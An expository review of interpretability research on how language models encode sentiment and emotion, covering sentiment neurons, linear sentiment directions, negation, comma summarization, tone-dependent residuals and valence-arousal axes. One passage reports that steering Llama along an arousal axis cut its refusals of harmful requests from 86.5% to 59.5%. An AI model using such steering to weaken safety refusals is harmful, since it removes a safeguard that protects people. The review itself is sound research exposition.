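A more telling case kept nearly everything the same except the data. *Learning to Generate Music With Sentiment* (2021) describes a multiplicative LSTM, also with 4,096 units, that learned to predict music instead of reviews. A probe with an L1 penalty used 161 units to classify the sentiment of a piece, and no single unit carried most of the signal. Even adjusting all 161 together did not make the network write consistently negative music. The comparison is imperfect because the labels also differed and the mood of a melody may be harder to infer. But it shows that this architecture and penalty are not enough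 to produce a sentiment neuron.

The penalty could not have created the unit, because it applied only to the probe, after the network was trained. It could make the unit look more exclusive than it was by setting the weights of weaker units to zero, as with unit B above. The 92.30% accuracy from a cut-off on one unit does not depend on the penalty. The most likely explanation is therefore a combination of training data in which sentiment mattered constantly and gates that made it easy to store in one number. This could be tested by training the same network on mixed text, and a network without separate gates on the same reviews.

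The sign of the unit is arbitrary. In Donnelly and Roegiest's retrained network and in NVIDIA's, the corresponding unit was high for negative reviews and low for positive ones.

### Do single neurons carry single concepts?

OpenAI believed in 2017 that its result reflected a general property of certain large networks trained to predict what comes next. For some years, work on other networks suggested otherwise. In a transformer, "neuron" usually means a unit inside a feed-forward block. It computes one number at each position and adds a fixed vector, multiplied by that number, to the residual stream. Many of these neurons appeared to be polysemantic, responding to several unrelated things. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores the concepts in overlapping combinations of neurons. Many researchers turned to sparse autoencoders,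 which are separate networks trained to re-express the hidden states as a longer list of cleaner features.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that most of this was a misreading. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative values as separate "poles" and estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, about 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. A 2023 OpenAI project that Cammarata started had found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The change comes partly from better tools and partly from newer architectures. When Cammarata retrained an old image model with the same size and data but an improved architecture, nearly every neuron in its last layer became easy to interpret. This fits the suggestion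 that architecture partly determines whether concepts line up with units.

On this account, many apparent mixtures are extensions of one idea. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which contains neither string. Whether this counts as one job depends partly on the definition, and Cammarata presents the 90% as a rough number that depends on how weak activations are counted.

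In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) avoid some of this difficulty by looking at what a neuron adds to the output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B activates for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the Gospel writer John. It looks polysemantic from its inputs, but in both cases it makes the word "John" more likely. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. In *Part 2*, they report that the vectors of individual neurons steer a model about as well as trained methods do, which is a modern counterpart to fixing the sentiment neuron at +1.

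Other work supports the practical case for neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons give as sparse a description of a model's computation as sparse autoencoders do. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, found that silencing the weakest 92.2% of the activations studied in a newer Qwen model raised its loss by only 2.9%. It also found some neurons that are genuinely polysemantic.

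Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an article in *MIT Technology Review*. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the silencing test on 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them, from about 14,000 per token in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 286,000 in the largest. This result shows how many neurons take part in a prediction but does not test the 90% estimate.

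Even if the estimate is right, it doesn't follow that transformers have a sentiment neuron, because a neuron can represent only one concept while many other neurons also represent that concept. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, most of which represent something related to the fact. Donnelly and Roegiest similarly found one readable unit and plenty of sentiment information outside it. Emotion may be concentrated in fewer neurons. In *Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2025), silencing the two to four highest-ranked neurons in each layer caused most of the drop in a model's emotion score, and silencing up to 128 per layer added little. Even two to four neurons per layer, though, add up to a large group across a whole model.

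Transformers can also store a property such as sentiment in the residual stream. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects concepts to overlap there, where the need for compression is greater, but not in the MLP neurons, where overlap would cause too much interference. Sentiment in GPT-2 Small fits this view. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) describes neurons that respond to narrow patterns, such as "however" after something negative, and write to a shared sentiment direction.

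## A sentiment direction in transformer models

A direction can draw on every number in the residual stream, so it can represent sentiment that isn't visible in any single unit. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023), Curt Tigges, Oskar Hollinsworth, Atticus Geiger and Neel Nanda looked for such a direction in GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and Pythia, a set of open models built for research. The versions they used had between 85 million and 2.8 billion parameters and are small and old by current standards.

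### Five ways to find the direction

The team started with template reviews such as "I thought this movie was incredible, I enjoyed it. Conclusion: This movie is". The adjective and verb were either both positive or both negative, and everything else stayed the same, so the topic could not explain a difference between positive and negative reviews. A model that follows the sentiment should continue with a matching word like "great" or "terrible". The team used 55 adjectives to find the direction and held out another 30 adjectives and all eight verbs for testing. Some labels are debatable, such as "modern" as positive and "ancient" as negative.

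They recorded the residual stream at the adjective and applied five methods to the resulting states. The simplest, the mean difference, subtracts the average negative state from the average positive one:

d = (1/|P|) Σ a(p) − (1/|N|) Σ a(n),

where P and N are the sets of positive and negative reviews, the sums run over their members, and a is the state at the adjective. If two positive reviews had the states (3, 4) and (5, 2), and two negative ones had (−1, 3) and (−3, 3), the averages would be (4, 3) and (−2, 3), and the direction would be (6, 0).

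Logistic regression, the linear probe from earlier sections, also uses the labels, and its weights give the direction. K-means and principal component analysis don't use the labels. K-means sorts the states into two clusters and takes the line from one cluster's centre to the other's. Principal component analysis finds the direction along which the states vary most. Both methods found sentiment, which is informative because either could have picked up some other difference between adjectives, such as how common they are.

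Distributed alignment search starts with an arbitrary direction, swaps the values along it between positive and negative reviews, and adjusts the direction step by step so that the swap changes the model's next word as much as possible.

The team compared the five directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for directions that point the same way and 0 for directions at right angles. In the first layer of GPT-2 Small, the directions found by mean difference and logistic regression had a similarity of 0.991, or about 8 degrees apart. The least similar pair, from k-means and alignment search, had a similarity of 0.726, or about 43 degrees apart. None of the five had a similarity above 0.024 with a random direction.

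Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues regard the five directions as noisy estimates of one underlying direction. That is plausible, since two random directions in a 768-dimensional space are almost always nearly perpendicular. But when two directions are 43 degrees apart, nearly half of the squared length of one comes from a component perpendicular to the other, so they could behave differently.

The team also tested the direction on ordinary web text by having GPT-4 label the sentiment of words in context. Among words with the top and bottom 0.1% of values, the labels agreed with the direction 78% of the time when it was found with k-means and 89% when it was found with logistic regression. Words in the middle of the range were mostly neutral. People checked GPT-4's labels only briefly. First-layer states also mostly reflect the word at their own position, so a direction that only separates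 positive words from negative ones, regardless of context, could produce this result. A direction learned from English adjectives also gave values that looked sensible for the opening of *Harry Potter* in French, though only from the middle layers of a Pythia model onward.

### Changing the verdict along one line

To find out whether the models use the direction, the team patched only the part of a state that lies along it. If d has length 1, h is the state in the original review and h′ is the state in a review of the opposite sentiment, the patched state is

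h − (h·d)d + (h′·d)d.

With d = (1, 0), patching from (−2, 7) into (3, 4) gives (−2, 4). The first number changes and the second, which might hold the topic, stays the same.

They measured the effect in logits, the scores a model gives candidate words before converting the scores to probabilities. The difference between two words' logits is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. A prediction "flips" when this difference changes sign.

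To test the directions on real text, the team took phrases from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, excluded the 17% that Pythia 1.4B misclassified, and made 460 pairs of phrases with equal length and opposite sentiment. The directions still came from the template adjectives.

| Direction | Template reviews flipped | Treebank phrases flipped | Change in treebank logit difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
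| Alignment search | 100% | 53.5% | 47.0% |
| Mean difference | 81.8% | 17.4% | 27.5% |
| Logistic regression | 86.4% | 16.8% | 30.8% |
| K-means | 72.7% | 14.8% | 22.1% |
| Principal component | 72.7% | 12.3% | 17.8% |
| Random | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.1% |

Changing one of the 2,048 dimensions in a single layer reversed more than half of the model's sentiment classifications on phrases unlike the templates. Each figure comes from the best-performing layer, which slightly inflates the results for all the methods. The best layers for the treebank were in the middle of the model. We would expect the first layer to work best if the direction were only a property of the input words.

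Alignment search may have done better than the other methods because it alone took the output into account, and so came closer to the direction the model uses. Or it may have found a direction that works by pushing the model into states that never occur in normal use. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues acknowledge this second possibility, as well as the risk of overfitting, where the method exploits chance features of its training examples. Overfitting to the templates cannot explain success on the treebank, but overfitting did appear when they let the method use more dimensions. The fit to the training examples improved, while the share of treebank phrases flipped fell to 49.0% with two dimensions and 39.4% with three.

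The results from the simpler methods are safer to rely on. Those methods flipped the model's verdict on 12% to 17% of the phrases, 20 to 30 times as many as a random direction did. This is evidence that the model uses the direction, but changing it in one layer leaves most verdicts the same.

Steering gave a similar result. In a demonstration on a single prompt, the team gave GPT-2 Small the start of an enthusiastic film review and subtracted growing multiples of the direction while it wrote the rest. The continuations became steadily more negative, and by a multiple of 17 they were extremely negative but still partly coherent.

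Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, ran a broader test on two newer but still small models, Qwen2.5 0.5B and 3B. They computed a mean-difference direction from labelled texts, then added or subtracted a vector along it, 5% as long as the hidden state, at each token. On film-review sentences, this changed the odds of the answer "positive" over "negative" by a factor of about 3 in the smaller model and 10 in the larger. The most effective of 50 random directions changed the odds by factors of about 1.2 and 1.6. On tweets, the sentiment direction had only about twice the effect of the best random one. They computed the sentiment directions from the same kind of text as the test sentences, which is an easier test than computing a direction from templates and applying it to the treebank.

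### Negation

In the first couple of layers of GPT-2 Small, the states at "fail" and "doubt" in "You never fail. Don't doubt it" lie on the negative side of the k-means direction. A list of positive and negative words would likewise mark both words as negative, whatever the context. A few layers later, the states have moved to the positive side, in line with what the phrases mean.

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues collected 27 examples of this kind of negation and compared the negated word's value after the first layer with its value after the tenth. The value changed sign in 26 of the 27 examples with the k-means direction, in all 27 with logistic regression, and in 21 with the principal component.

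They also traced how the model processes "I would not hesitate". An attention block has several heads, each of which copies information from selected earlier positions. One early head attends from "hesitate" to the preceding word when that word is "not", but not when it is "always". Two layers later, a feed-forward neuron activates on "hesitate" after a negation and adds a vector close to the sentiment direction. The team presents this as an anecdote because it concerns one neuron and one phrase.

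The same word gets opposite values depending on its neighbours, so a simple word list cannot explain these results. But they do not show that the model follows an argument across a whole review, because a classifier that counts two-word phrases could also learn that "don't doubt" is positive.

### Sentiment stored at commas, full stops and nouns

When GPT-2 Small completes a template review, some of its attention heads attend directly from the last position to "incredible" and "enjoyed". Others copy the sentiment to the second "movie" in the template, and later heads copy it from there to the last position. The team calls this indirect route the summarization motif, because a word with no sentiment of its own comes to hold the sentiment of what preceded it. The route has little effect in this short template. The two main heads that write to "movie" accounted for about 7% and 4% of the logit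 difference through it.

The motif was more important in a harder task that the team gave to Pythia 2.8B. In each story, one person hates parties and avoids them, while another loves parties and joins them. Both receive an invitation to a gala. The text ends with something like "John feels very", and the model should add "excited" or "nervous". Every story contains one of each kind of person, so the model can't rely on the overall tone and has to connect the right attitude to the right name. The attention heads that mattered most attended mainly to the comma after "John hates parties".

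The team measured how much the commas contributed by patching in values from a story with the two attitudes swapped. They held the attention patterns fixed so that later positions attended to the same places as before.

| Values patched | Change in logit difference |
| --- | --- |
| Whole phrases, including the commas | −75% |
| Words before the commas only | −38% |
| Commas only | −37% |

The commas therefore carried about as much usable information as the words. The commas are identical in both versions of the story, so any difference must come from what the model stored there after processing "hates" or "loves". The attitude is John's, and the narrator expresses none, so what the model stores at these commas is not specific to the author of the text.

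The team then lengthened the stories by adding irrelevant sentences, such as ones about someone's red hat, after each stated preference. For each length, they divided the effect of patching the full stops by the effect of patching the phrases before them.

| Irrelevant tokens after each preference | Effect of full stops relative to phrases |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.63 |
| 18 | 0.92 |
| 22 | 1.15 |

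At 22 tokens, the full stops had 15% more effect than the phrases. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that models with longer inputs may rely even more on summaries at full stops. They describe this as a first step, and the evidence comes from one model and one kind of story.

Later work suggests that models differ in how much they rely on punctuation. *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (2025) set the hidden states at chosen tokens to zero while models answered questions. In the later layers of GPT-2, the states at full stops and question marks were sufficient to preserve high performance, and performance collapsed without them. In a Gemma model, punctuation was sufficient at three layers but was not both sufficient and necessary at any layer. In a DeepSeek model, it was necessary only in the first layer.

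In *LLM-Microscope*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) found that deleting commas, articles and other minor tokens consistently lowered models' scores on a test of general knowledge and one of long-text reasoning. This fits the idea that such tokens store context, but the scores may also have dropped because the deletions left ungrammatical text of a kind the models rarely saw in training.

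### How much of the task depends on the direction

The story experiments show that there is information at the commas, but not that it lies along the sentiment direction, because the patches replaced more than that direction. To test whether it does, the team returned to the Stanford treebank and selected reviews that contained at least one comma and that Pythia 2.8B classified correctly. Accuracy on these reviews was therefore 100% before ablation, and guessing would give 50%, so an ablation that reduced the model to chance would lower accuracy by 50 points.

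Removing the direction found by alignment search from every token at every layer lowered accuracy from 100% to 62%. Chance is 50%, so this eliminated 76% of the accuracy above chance. Removing the direction only at commas lowered accuracy to 82%, eliminating 36% of the accuracy above chance.

| Intervention | Fall in logit difference | Accuracy afterwards | Share of above-chance accuracy lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
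| Remove random directions everywhere | under 1% | over 99% | under 2% |
| Remove sentiment direction everywhere | 71% | 62% | 76% |
| Remove sentiment direction at commas | 18% | 82% | 36% |
| Replace each comma's state with the average comma | 17% | 81% | 38% |

The commas thus account for 18 of the 38 points, or nearly half of the direction's effect on accuracy. Measured by logit difference, which also captures changes too small to flip the model's classification, their share is 18/71, or about a quarter. The accuracy figure depends heavily on reviews where the model was already close to undecided, so the logit difference probably better indicates how much sentiment information passes through commas.

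Replacing the whole state at each comma hurt performance only slightly more than removing just the sentiment direction. The other information at the commas therefore seems to have mattered little for judging the review.

The comparison with random directions is weaker evidence than it appears, because hidden states usually have a much larger component along a meaningful direction than along a random one, so removing the meaningful one changes the state more. Khan and colleagues measured this effect in their Qwen models using a seven-dimensional space derived from emotion labels, which contained 41% to 67% of the sentiment direction's squared length. Removing that space lowered accuracy on tweets by 9.3 points in the smaller model and 9.7 in the larger, compared with 0.8 and 0.5 for random spaces of the same dimension. But it also changed the states about 6 and 23 times as much as removing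 the random spaces did, measured by squared length.

When Khan and colleagues scaled the removal down so that it changed the models' states no more than a random removal does, the extra loss on tweets was only 2.4 and 1.1 points. On film-review sentences it was about 0.6 points in both models, too little to distinguish from chance after correcting for the number of tests. But this matched test errs in the other direction, because in the larger model it removed only about a fifth of the emotion component and left most of the information in place. Neither test shows exactly how much these models depend on that component. A similar control might shrink the 76% figure for Pythia, but the 38-point loss there is far larger than any in the Qwen experiments.

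*Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026) reports the effect of removing a positive-negative axis from three newer language models on the accuracy of a separate probe, trained on the unaltered hidden states. Removing the axis lowered the probe's accuracy far more than removing random directions of equal length, which lowered it by at most 0.88 points. The result shows that the probe depended on the axis, but does not establish whether the models do.

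### One direction or two

The sentiment direction, which runs from negative to positive, might be the difference between two separate directions, one for praise and one for complaint. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the question has no definite answer. They also found a direction that separates emotionally charged words from neutral ones. If x is that direction and y is the sentiment direction, then p = x + y points toward praise and n = x − y toward complaint. Conversely, x = (p + n)/2 and y = (p − n)/2. Both pairs span the same plane, so neither description is geometrically more correct.

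The model might still process positive and negative sentiment in different layers. *Negative Before Positive* (Venkatesh, 2026) tested this on three small Llama and Qwen models using sets of three sentences about the same subject, such as being accepted by a PhD programme, being rejected by it, and receiving an email about it. Patching hidden states from the good-news sentence into the neutral one had the largest effect 53% to 66% of the way through the layers, compared with 14% to 27% for the bad-news sentence.

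This is hard to interpret because Venkatesh compared the probability of warm words such as "congratulations" with that of a "negative" list of mostly flat replies, such as "okay" and "noted". The score therefore measures warmth more than the difference between good and bad. Even if the two peaks are real, early layers could place bad news on the same line that later layers use for good news.

The 2023 team raises a more serious possibility, that their direction may be an average of several more specific sentiment directions that point roughly the same way. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) pursues this idea and is discussed in the next section.

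The direction also leaves part of the models' behaviour unexplained. Pythia 2.8B still scored 12 points above chance after the direction was removed everywhere. In the template reviews, patching the full output of GPT-2's nine main heads at the adjective and verb flipped 97% of predictions, while patching only the part along the sentiment direction flipped 58.3%. Some of the unexplained behaviour may come from components the researchers did not study, since they concentrated on attention heads, and some may come from other parts of the model compensating for the intervention. The researchers also warn that small datasets, combined with many possible settings and measures, make it easy to get flattering results by accident.

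### Probing Llama models layer by layer

Di Palma, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *LLaMAs Have Feelings Too*, examined where sentiment can be read in the chat versions of three newer models, Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B. They trained twelve kinds of classifier on every layer, using three sets of film reviews and a set of short texts labelled with one of six emotions. Linear probes were among the best classifiers on the last token's states, so these models too represent positive and negative sentiment roughly as a direction.

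They also compared ways of turning a text's many hidden states into one vector. The usual choice is the last token's state, which in this kind of model is the only one that can draw on the whole text. The alternatives pool the states of all the tokens, for example by averaging them or by joining their element-wise averages, maxima and minima into one longer vector.

| Model | IMDB, last token | IMDB, pooled | Six emotions, last token | Six emotions, pooled |
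| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 1B (16 layers) | 90.1% (layer 8) | 94.0% (layer 8) | 68.3% (layer 7) | 78.8% (layers 1 and 10) |
| Llama 3.2 3B (28 layers) | 91.8% (layer 13) | 95.2% (layer 4) | 69.4% (layer 4) | 82.2% (layer 1) |
| Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) | 92.7% (layer 11) | 95.8% (layer 4) | 68.9% (layer 4) | 86.9% (layer 0) |

Di Palma and colleagues conclude that the middle layers represent positive and negative sentiment best and the early layers represent emotions best. Their results support the first claim mainly for the last token. With pooling, the best IMDB probes for the two larger models were at layer 4, and on the Stanford sentences the 8B model scored 96.05% at layer 3 and 95.99% at layer 14, a negligible difference. The best layer probably depends on which tokens the probe reads because sentiment is present at the charged words from the start, while attention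 needs several layers to bring it to the end of the text.

The high emotion scores at layers 0 and 1 may come from probes that simply detect words such as "terrified" or "grateful". Di Palma and colleagues compared their probes with prompted models and with other models trained for the task, but these comparisons cannot rule this out.

The probes also recovered more information than the models' own answers showed, as in Tam's test on political tweets. The 1B model classified 72.1% of the Stanford sentences correctly when asked directly with no examples, while the best probe on its states reached 94.5%. For the 8B model the figures were 93.4% and 96.1%, so the gap shrank from 22 points to less than 3. The comparison favoured the probes, which had been trained on 6,920 labelled sentences. The step-by-step prompt was also unusual because it told the models to reason privately and output only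 a number, so they could not write out the steps. On the six emotions, even the 8B model's best prompted score, 56.1%, was 31 points below the probe's.

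## Tone, audience and emotion beyond positive and negative

People word the same complaint differently for a manager, a friend and a child. If the sentiment direction is an average of several more specific directions, as Tigges and colleagues suspected, comparing texts that differ in tone and audience is a natural way to look for them. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, a 2026 paper by Hongfei Du and four colleagues at William & Mary, varies both while keeping the event the same.

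The team had GPT-4o outline everyday events, such as a restaurant changing a reservation time, each with one good and one bad outcome. GPT-4o then wrote both outcomes in four tones (formal, casual, enthusiastic and restrained) and for four audiences (specialists, the general public, children and peers). Of 300 outlines, 221 passed the quality checks, which gave 3,536 texts (221 outlines × 8 tones or audiences × 2 outcomes). One person checked 80 pairs of texts without seeing the labels and matched every text to its intended tone or audience. The team then ran the texts through the chat versions of Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B, all small models from 2023 and 2024.

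### A shared direction and a large remainder

For an event s and a tone or audience u, the sentiment difference is

Δ(s, u) = h(positive text) − h(negative text),

where h is a hidden state from one layer, either at the last token or averaged over all tokens. The shared direction B is the sum of these differences over 155 training events and all eight tones and audiences, scaled to length 1:

B = Σ Δ(s, u) / ‖Σ Δ(s, u)‖.

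The residual is what remains of one difference after removing the part along B:

R(s, u) = Δ(s, u) − (Δ(s, u)·B) B.

Suppose the difference is (2, 3) for a formal pair and (2, −3) for a casual one. They add up to (4, 0), so B, the unit vector in that direction, is (1, 0). The average difference lies exactly along B, but removing B from each difference leaves residuals of (0, 3) and (0, −3), which are 3/√13, or about 83%, of the original length.

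The real data have both features. On 33 held-out test events, the average difference over all tones, or over all audiences, had a median cosine similarity with B of 0.953 to 0.975, depending on the model and how the team summarized the hidden states. Removing B from individual differences left 0.833 to 0.909 of their length, so B accounted for only 17% to 30% of the squared length of a typical difference.

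The cosine can be this high because averaging cancels the parts of the differences that the pairs do not share. Suppose every difference has length 1, 20% of its squared length lies along B, and the rest points in an independent random direction for each pair. Averaging 33 pairs leaves the squared length along B at 0.2 but shrinks the rest from 0.8 to 0.8/33, or about 0.024. The cosine between the average and B is then √(0.2/0.224), or about 0.944, even though removing B from any single difference leaves √0.8, or 89%, of its length. The real averages covered four versions of each event, for a total of 132 differences. If those were all independent, the same calculation would give a cosine of 0.985. The reported cosines fall between these two values.

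So when the cosine is near 1, the remainder could be noise, as in this illustration, or it could depend on tone, as in the two-number example. To find out which, Du and colleagues averaged the training residuals for each tone and assigned each test residual to the tone with the nearest average. They compared the accuracy with the accuracy after shuffling the tone labels within each event, and did the same for audiences.

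| Model, last-token states | Cosine with B (tone, audience) | Length left after removing B | Tone accuracy above shuffled labels | Audience accuracy above shuffled labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.957, 0.966 | 87% | 33 points | 33 points |
| Mistral 7B | 0.953, 0.960 | 90% | 35 points | 28 points |
| Gemma 7B | 0.975, 0.975 | 83% | 36 points | 28 points |

The comparison is strict because the baseline is the 95th percentile of the shuffled scores. Averaging states over all tokens gave a smaller advantage of 11 to 22 points for tone and 5 to 20 for audience.

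This result is more specific than finding that models represent tone. If formality added the same vector to every formal text, that vector would cancel when the negative text is subtracted from the positive one. The residuals show that the change from bad news to good news differs between formal and casual writing. Word choice could explain much of this. The formal complaint about the reservation contains "unnecessary delays for the patrons", while the casual one contains "We got a confusing message", so the words that change between the negative and positive versions depend on the tone. The complaints also differ in point of view, because the casual narrator is one of the people who had to wait. Shuffling the labels does not control for word choice or point of view.

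### Removing tone and adding it

The four average residuals for tone differ along at most three dimensions, and two of these capture 92% to 95% of the variation among them. Du and colleagues removed all three from the test residuals and used a combined score to measure how well the tones still separated. The score fell to between 46% and 54% of its earlier value in the three models, and the equivalent score for audience fell to between 54% and 64%. Removing three random dimensions changed nothing, as expected in a space of 3,072 or 4,096 dimensions. Removing three dimensions found in the same way from shuffled labels is a fairer control, and it left the score at 97% to 99% of its earlier value.

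Like Donnelly and Roegiest's deletion of the sentiment neuron, this erasure was done after the model had processed the text. It locates information about tone in the stored vectors but cannot show whether the model uses that information.

To steer Llama's tone, the team gave it prompts that specified an event, its outcome and a source tone, such as formal, and added a vector for a different target tone at layer 20 while the model wrote one sentence. GPT-4o compared each result, without knowing which was which, with sentences written under four control conditions: no steering, a random direction, a wrong target tone and the opposite tone. It preferred the steered sentence in 564 of 608 comparisons (92.8%). Of the 152 steered sentences, 150 (98.7%) kept the requested good or bad outcome. Claude Sonnet 5 judged the same sentences and preferred the steered one 93.6% of the time, so the result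 doesn't depend on GPT-4o judging a vector derived from its own writing. Steering worked least well when making enthusiastic text restrained, where steering toward a wrong tone did as well or better in 10 of 32 comparisons.

At the strength the team chose, the vector added to the 4,096-number hidden state was 78% as long as the state itself (50/√4096), whereas Khan and colleagues shifted sentiment with a vector 5% as long as the state. The prompts also told the model to keep the outcome unchanged, which makes the 98.7% less remarkable.

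This test also steered with something other than the residuals. The steering vector was the average state for one tone minus the average over all four tones, with the part along B removed. Both averages included good and bad outcomes, so the vector captures the part of tone that cancels out of a sentiment difference. Its success is good evidence that Llama can change tone and sentiment separately, and a later section finds the same pattern for authors' styles. Whether Llama uses the tone-dependent part of sentiment remains untested.

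These results all come from text written by one model, and only Llama was steered. In a small check on sentences by a human writer, the formal–casual direction correctly ordered 18 of 20 pairs, while random directions averaged 10. In another small check, a vector for child-friendly writing, applied to 20 prompts for specialists, beat a random direction 19 times, though five of the outputs had visible flaws.

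### Valence and arousal

Anger and sadness are both negative, but a single positive–negative scale doesn't capture the difference between them. Psychologists often describe emotions by their valence, which runs from unpleasant to pleasant, and their arousal, which runs from calm to agitated or excited. Anger and sadness both have low valence, but arousal is high in anger and low in sadness. James Russell's 1980 "circumplex" model arranges emotions in a circle around these two axes.

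In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) looked for valence and arousal axes in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 14B. They used GoEmotions, a set of Reddit comments that human raters had labelled with 27 emotions or as neutral. For each emotion, they averaged the last-token states of the comments with that label and subtracted the average for neutral comments. They then found the main directions along which the 27 resulting vectors differ, and combined these directions to match valence and arousal scores that the model itself had given to the 27 emotion words.

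In Llama, the first direction alone had a correlation of up to 0.89 with valence, while no single direction exceeded 0.54 for arousal. Combining several directions raised the correlations to 0.97 and 0.87, but a fit with several adjustable weights and only 27 points can produce high correlations fairly easily. A better test used 44,728 English words that people had rated. The words' positions on the valence axis correlated at 0.71 with the ratings, which accounts for about half of the variation. For arousal, the correlation was 0.23, which accounts for about 5%. Sun and colleagues point out that a word out of context gives little sign of how worked up its user is.

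At full strength, steering Llama toward pleasantness or unpleasantness (the valence axis) changed the tone of its answers to neutral prompts by +0.75 or −0.73 on a five-point scale, scored by a separate model. At the same strength, adding arousal raised the arousal score by 0.50, but adding pleasantness raised it by almost as much, 0.49. In other tests at full strength, pushing toward unpleasantness made 84% to 94% of the outputs abnormal, so the most extreme scores may partly reflect damaged text.

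Arousal steering also changed how often Llama refused harmful requests, a behaviour that seems to have little to do with emotion. On one set of requests, a moderate increase in arousal cut refusals from 86.5% to 59.5%, and an equal decrease raised them to 93.5%. Sun and colleagues attribute this largely to vocabulary. Most of Llama's refusals open with "I can't", and the words typical of refusals lie toward the unpleasant, calm side of the two axes, so steering makes those words more or less likely. Steering may change tone in the same way, by acting on words with emotional associations, without the model representing anyone as calm or upset.

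Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, used the same comments and found a different shape. They asked Gemma 2 9B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 70B to name the emotion in each comment. For the comments each model labelled correctly, they averaged the hidden states over the whole prompt. They then trained a linear probe to distinguish each pair of emotions, treated its accuracy as the distance between the two, and mapped all the emotions in a way that preserved these distances as well as possible. The map was V-shaped, with neutral comments at the point and positive and negative emotions along the two arms. The maps matched human valence and arousal ratings better than chance in 36 of Gemma's 42 layers, 17 of Mistral's 32 and 34 of Llama's 80.

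A V shape makes sense if strong feelings, good or bad, also tend to be high in arousal. It is hard to tell whether this conflicts with the circle. Sun and colleagues measure roundness by dividing the average distance from the circle's centre by the standard deviation of those distances, and report 4.1 for Llama and 2.8 to 3.1 for the Qwen models. A shapeless round cloud of points would score about 1.9, so these are loose rings. They used neutral comments as the baseline and these do not appear on the map, so the region where the arms of a V would meet is missing.

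Choi and Weber's selection keeps a small share of the comments, since the models named the right emotion for only 14% to 21% of them. The hidden states also come from a model about to answer, so they may reflect its answer as well as the comment. The wrong answers support this, because when a model mistook one emotion for another, its states lay between the two, slightly nearer the labelled emotion in early layers and slightly nearer the mistaken one in late layers.

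### Emotion vectors from stories

In the largest study of this kind, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 205,200 short stories, twelve for each combination of 171 emotions and 100 topics, then recorded the model's hidden states as it read them. Because every emotion appeared with every topic, differences in topic could not easily be mistaken for differences in emotion. The researchers computed each emotion's vector by averaging the hidden states over its stories, starting at the fiftieth token, and subtracting the average over all emotions. They also removed the main directions along which emotionally neutral dialogues varied.

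Anthropic did not release the stories or the model. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, had Claude write a new set of the same size and ran them through a version of Gemma 2 27B with no assistant training. Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, used two smaller models, Apertus 8B and Gemma 4 E4B, and ran stories written by both through each one, with nine stories per emotion. All three teams compared the two main directions among the emotion vectors with human ratings.

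| Model reading the stories | Model that wrote them | Correlation with valence | Correlation with arousal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Gemma 2 27B | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Apertus 8B | Apertus 8B | 0.72 | 0.17 |
| Apertus 8B | Gemma 4 E4B | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | Apertus 8B | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | Gemma 4 E4B | 0.83 | 0.41 |

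The last four rows give each model's best layer, so their scores are somewhat inflated. Valence is still strong in every row, whichever model wrote the stories, but arousal is not. Both small models scored much higher on Gemma's stories than on Apertus's, so the low figures reflect the stories at least as much as the model reading them. Hollowell does not count arousal as replicated either, because the 0.67 held only in late layers and with all 171 emotions included.

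Much of the valence result may come from vocabulary. Hollowell repeated the analysis on Gemma's word vectors, before any layer had processed them, and found a correlation of 0.48 with valence. The correlation with arousal was 0.18 at that stage and rose to 0.67 two-thirds of the way through the model. In this model at least, the arousal result depends more on what the layers compute from context.

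The layers where the main direction tracks valence also differ between models. In Apertus, the main direction was almost unrelated to valence in the first half of the network. When Gemma 4 processed the Apertus stories, the relation peaked early and was nearly gone by layer 18. The emotions' overall arrangement changed little at that point, so van der Ben and colleagues conclude that valence was still represented but no longer aligned with the main direction.

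### Whose feeling is it?

The experiments described earlier all concern emotion, but they measured the feelings of different people. Those feelings can differ within one text or conversation. For example, a novelist can write calmly about a terrified character, and an assistant can reply cheerfully to a grieving user.

| Experiment | Text the model read | What the labels describe | What steering changed |
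| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Du and colleagues | Event reports by GPT-4o | Whether an outcome was good or bad | Tone of the model's sentence |
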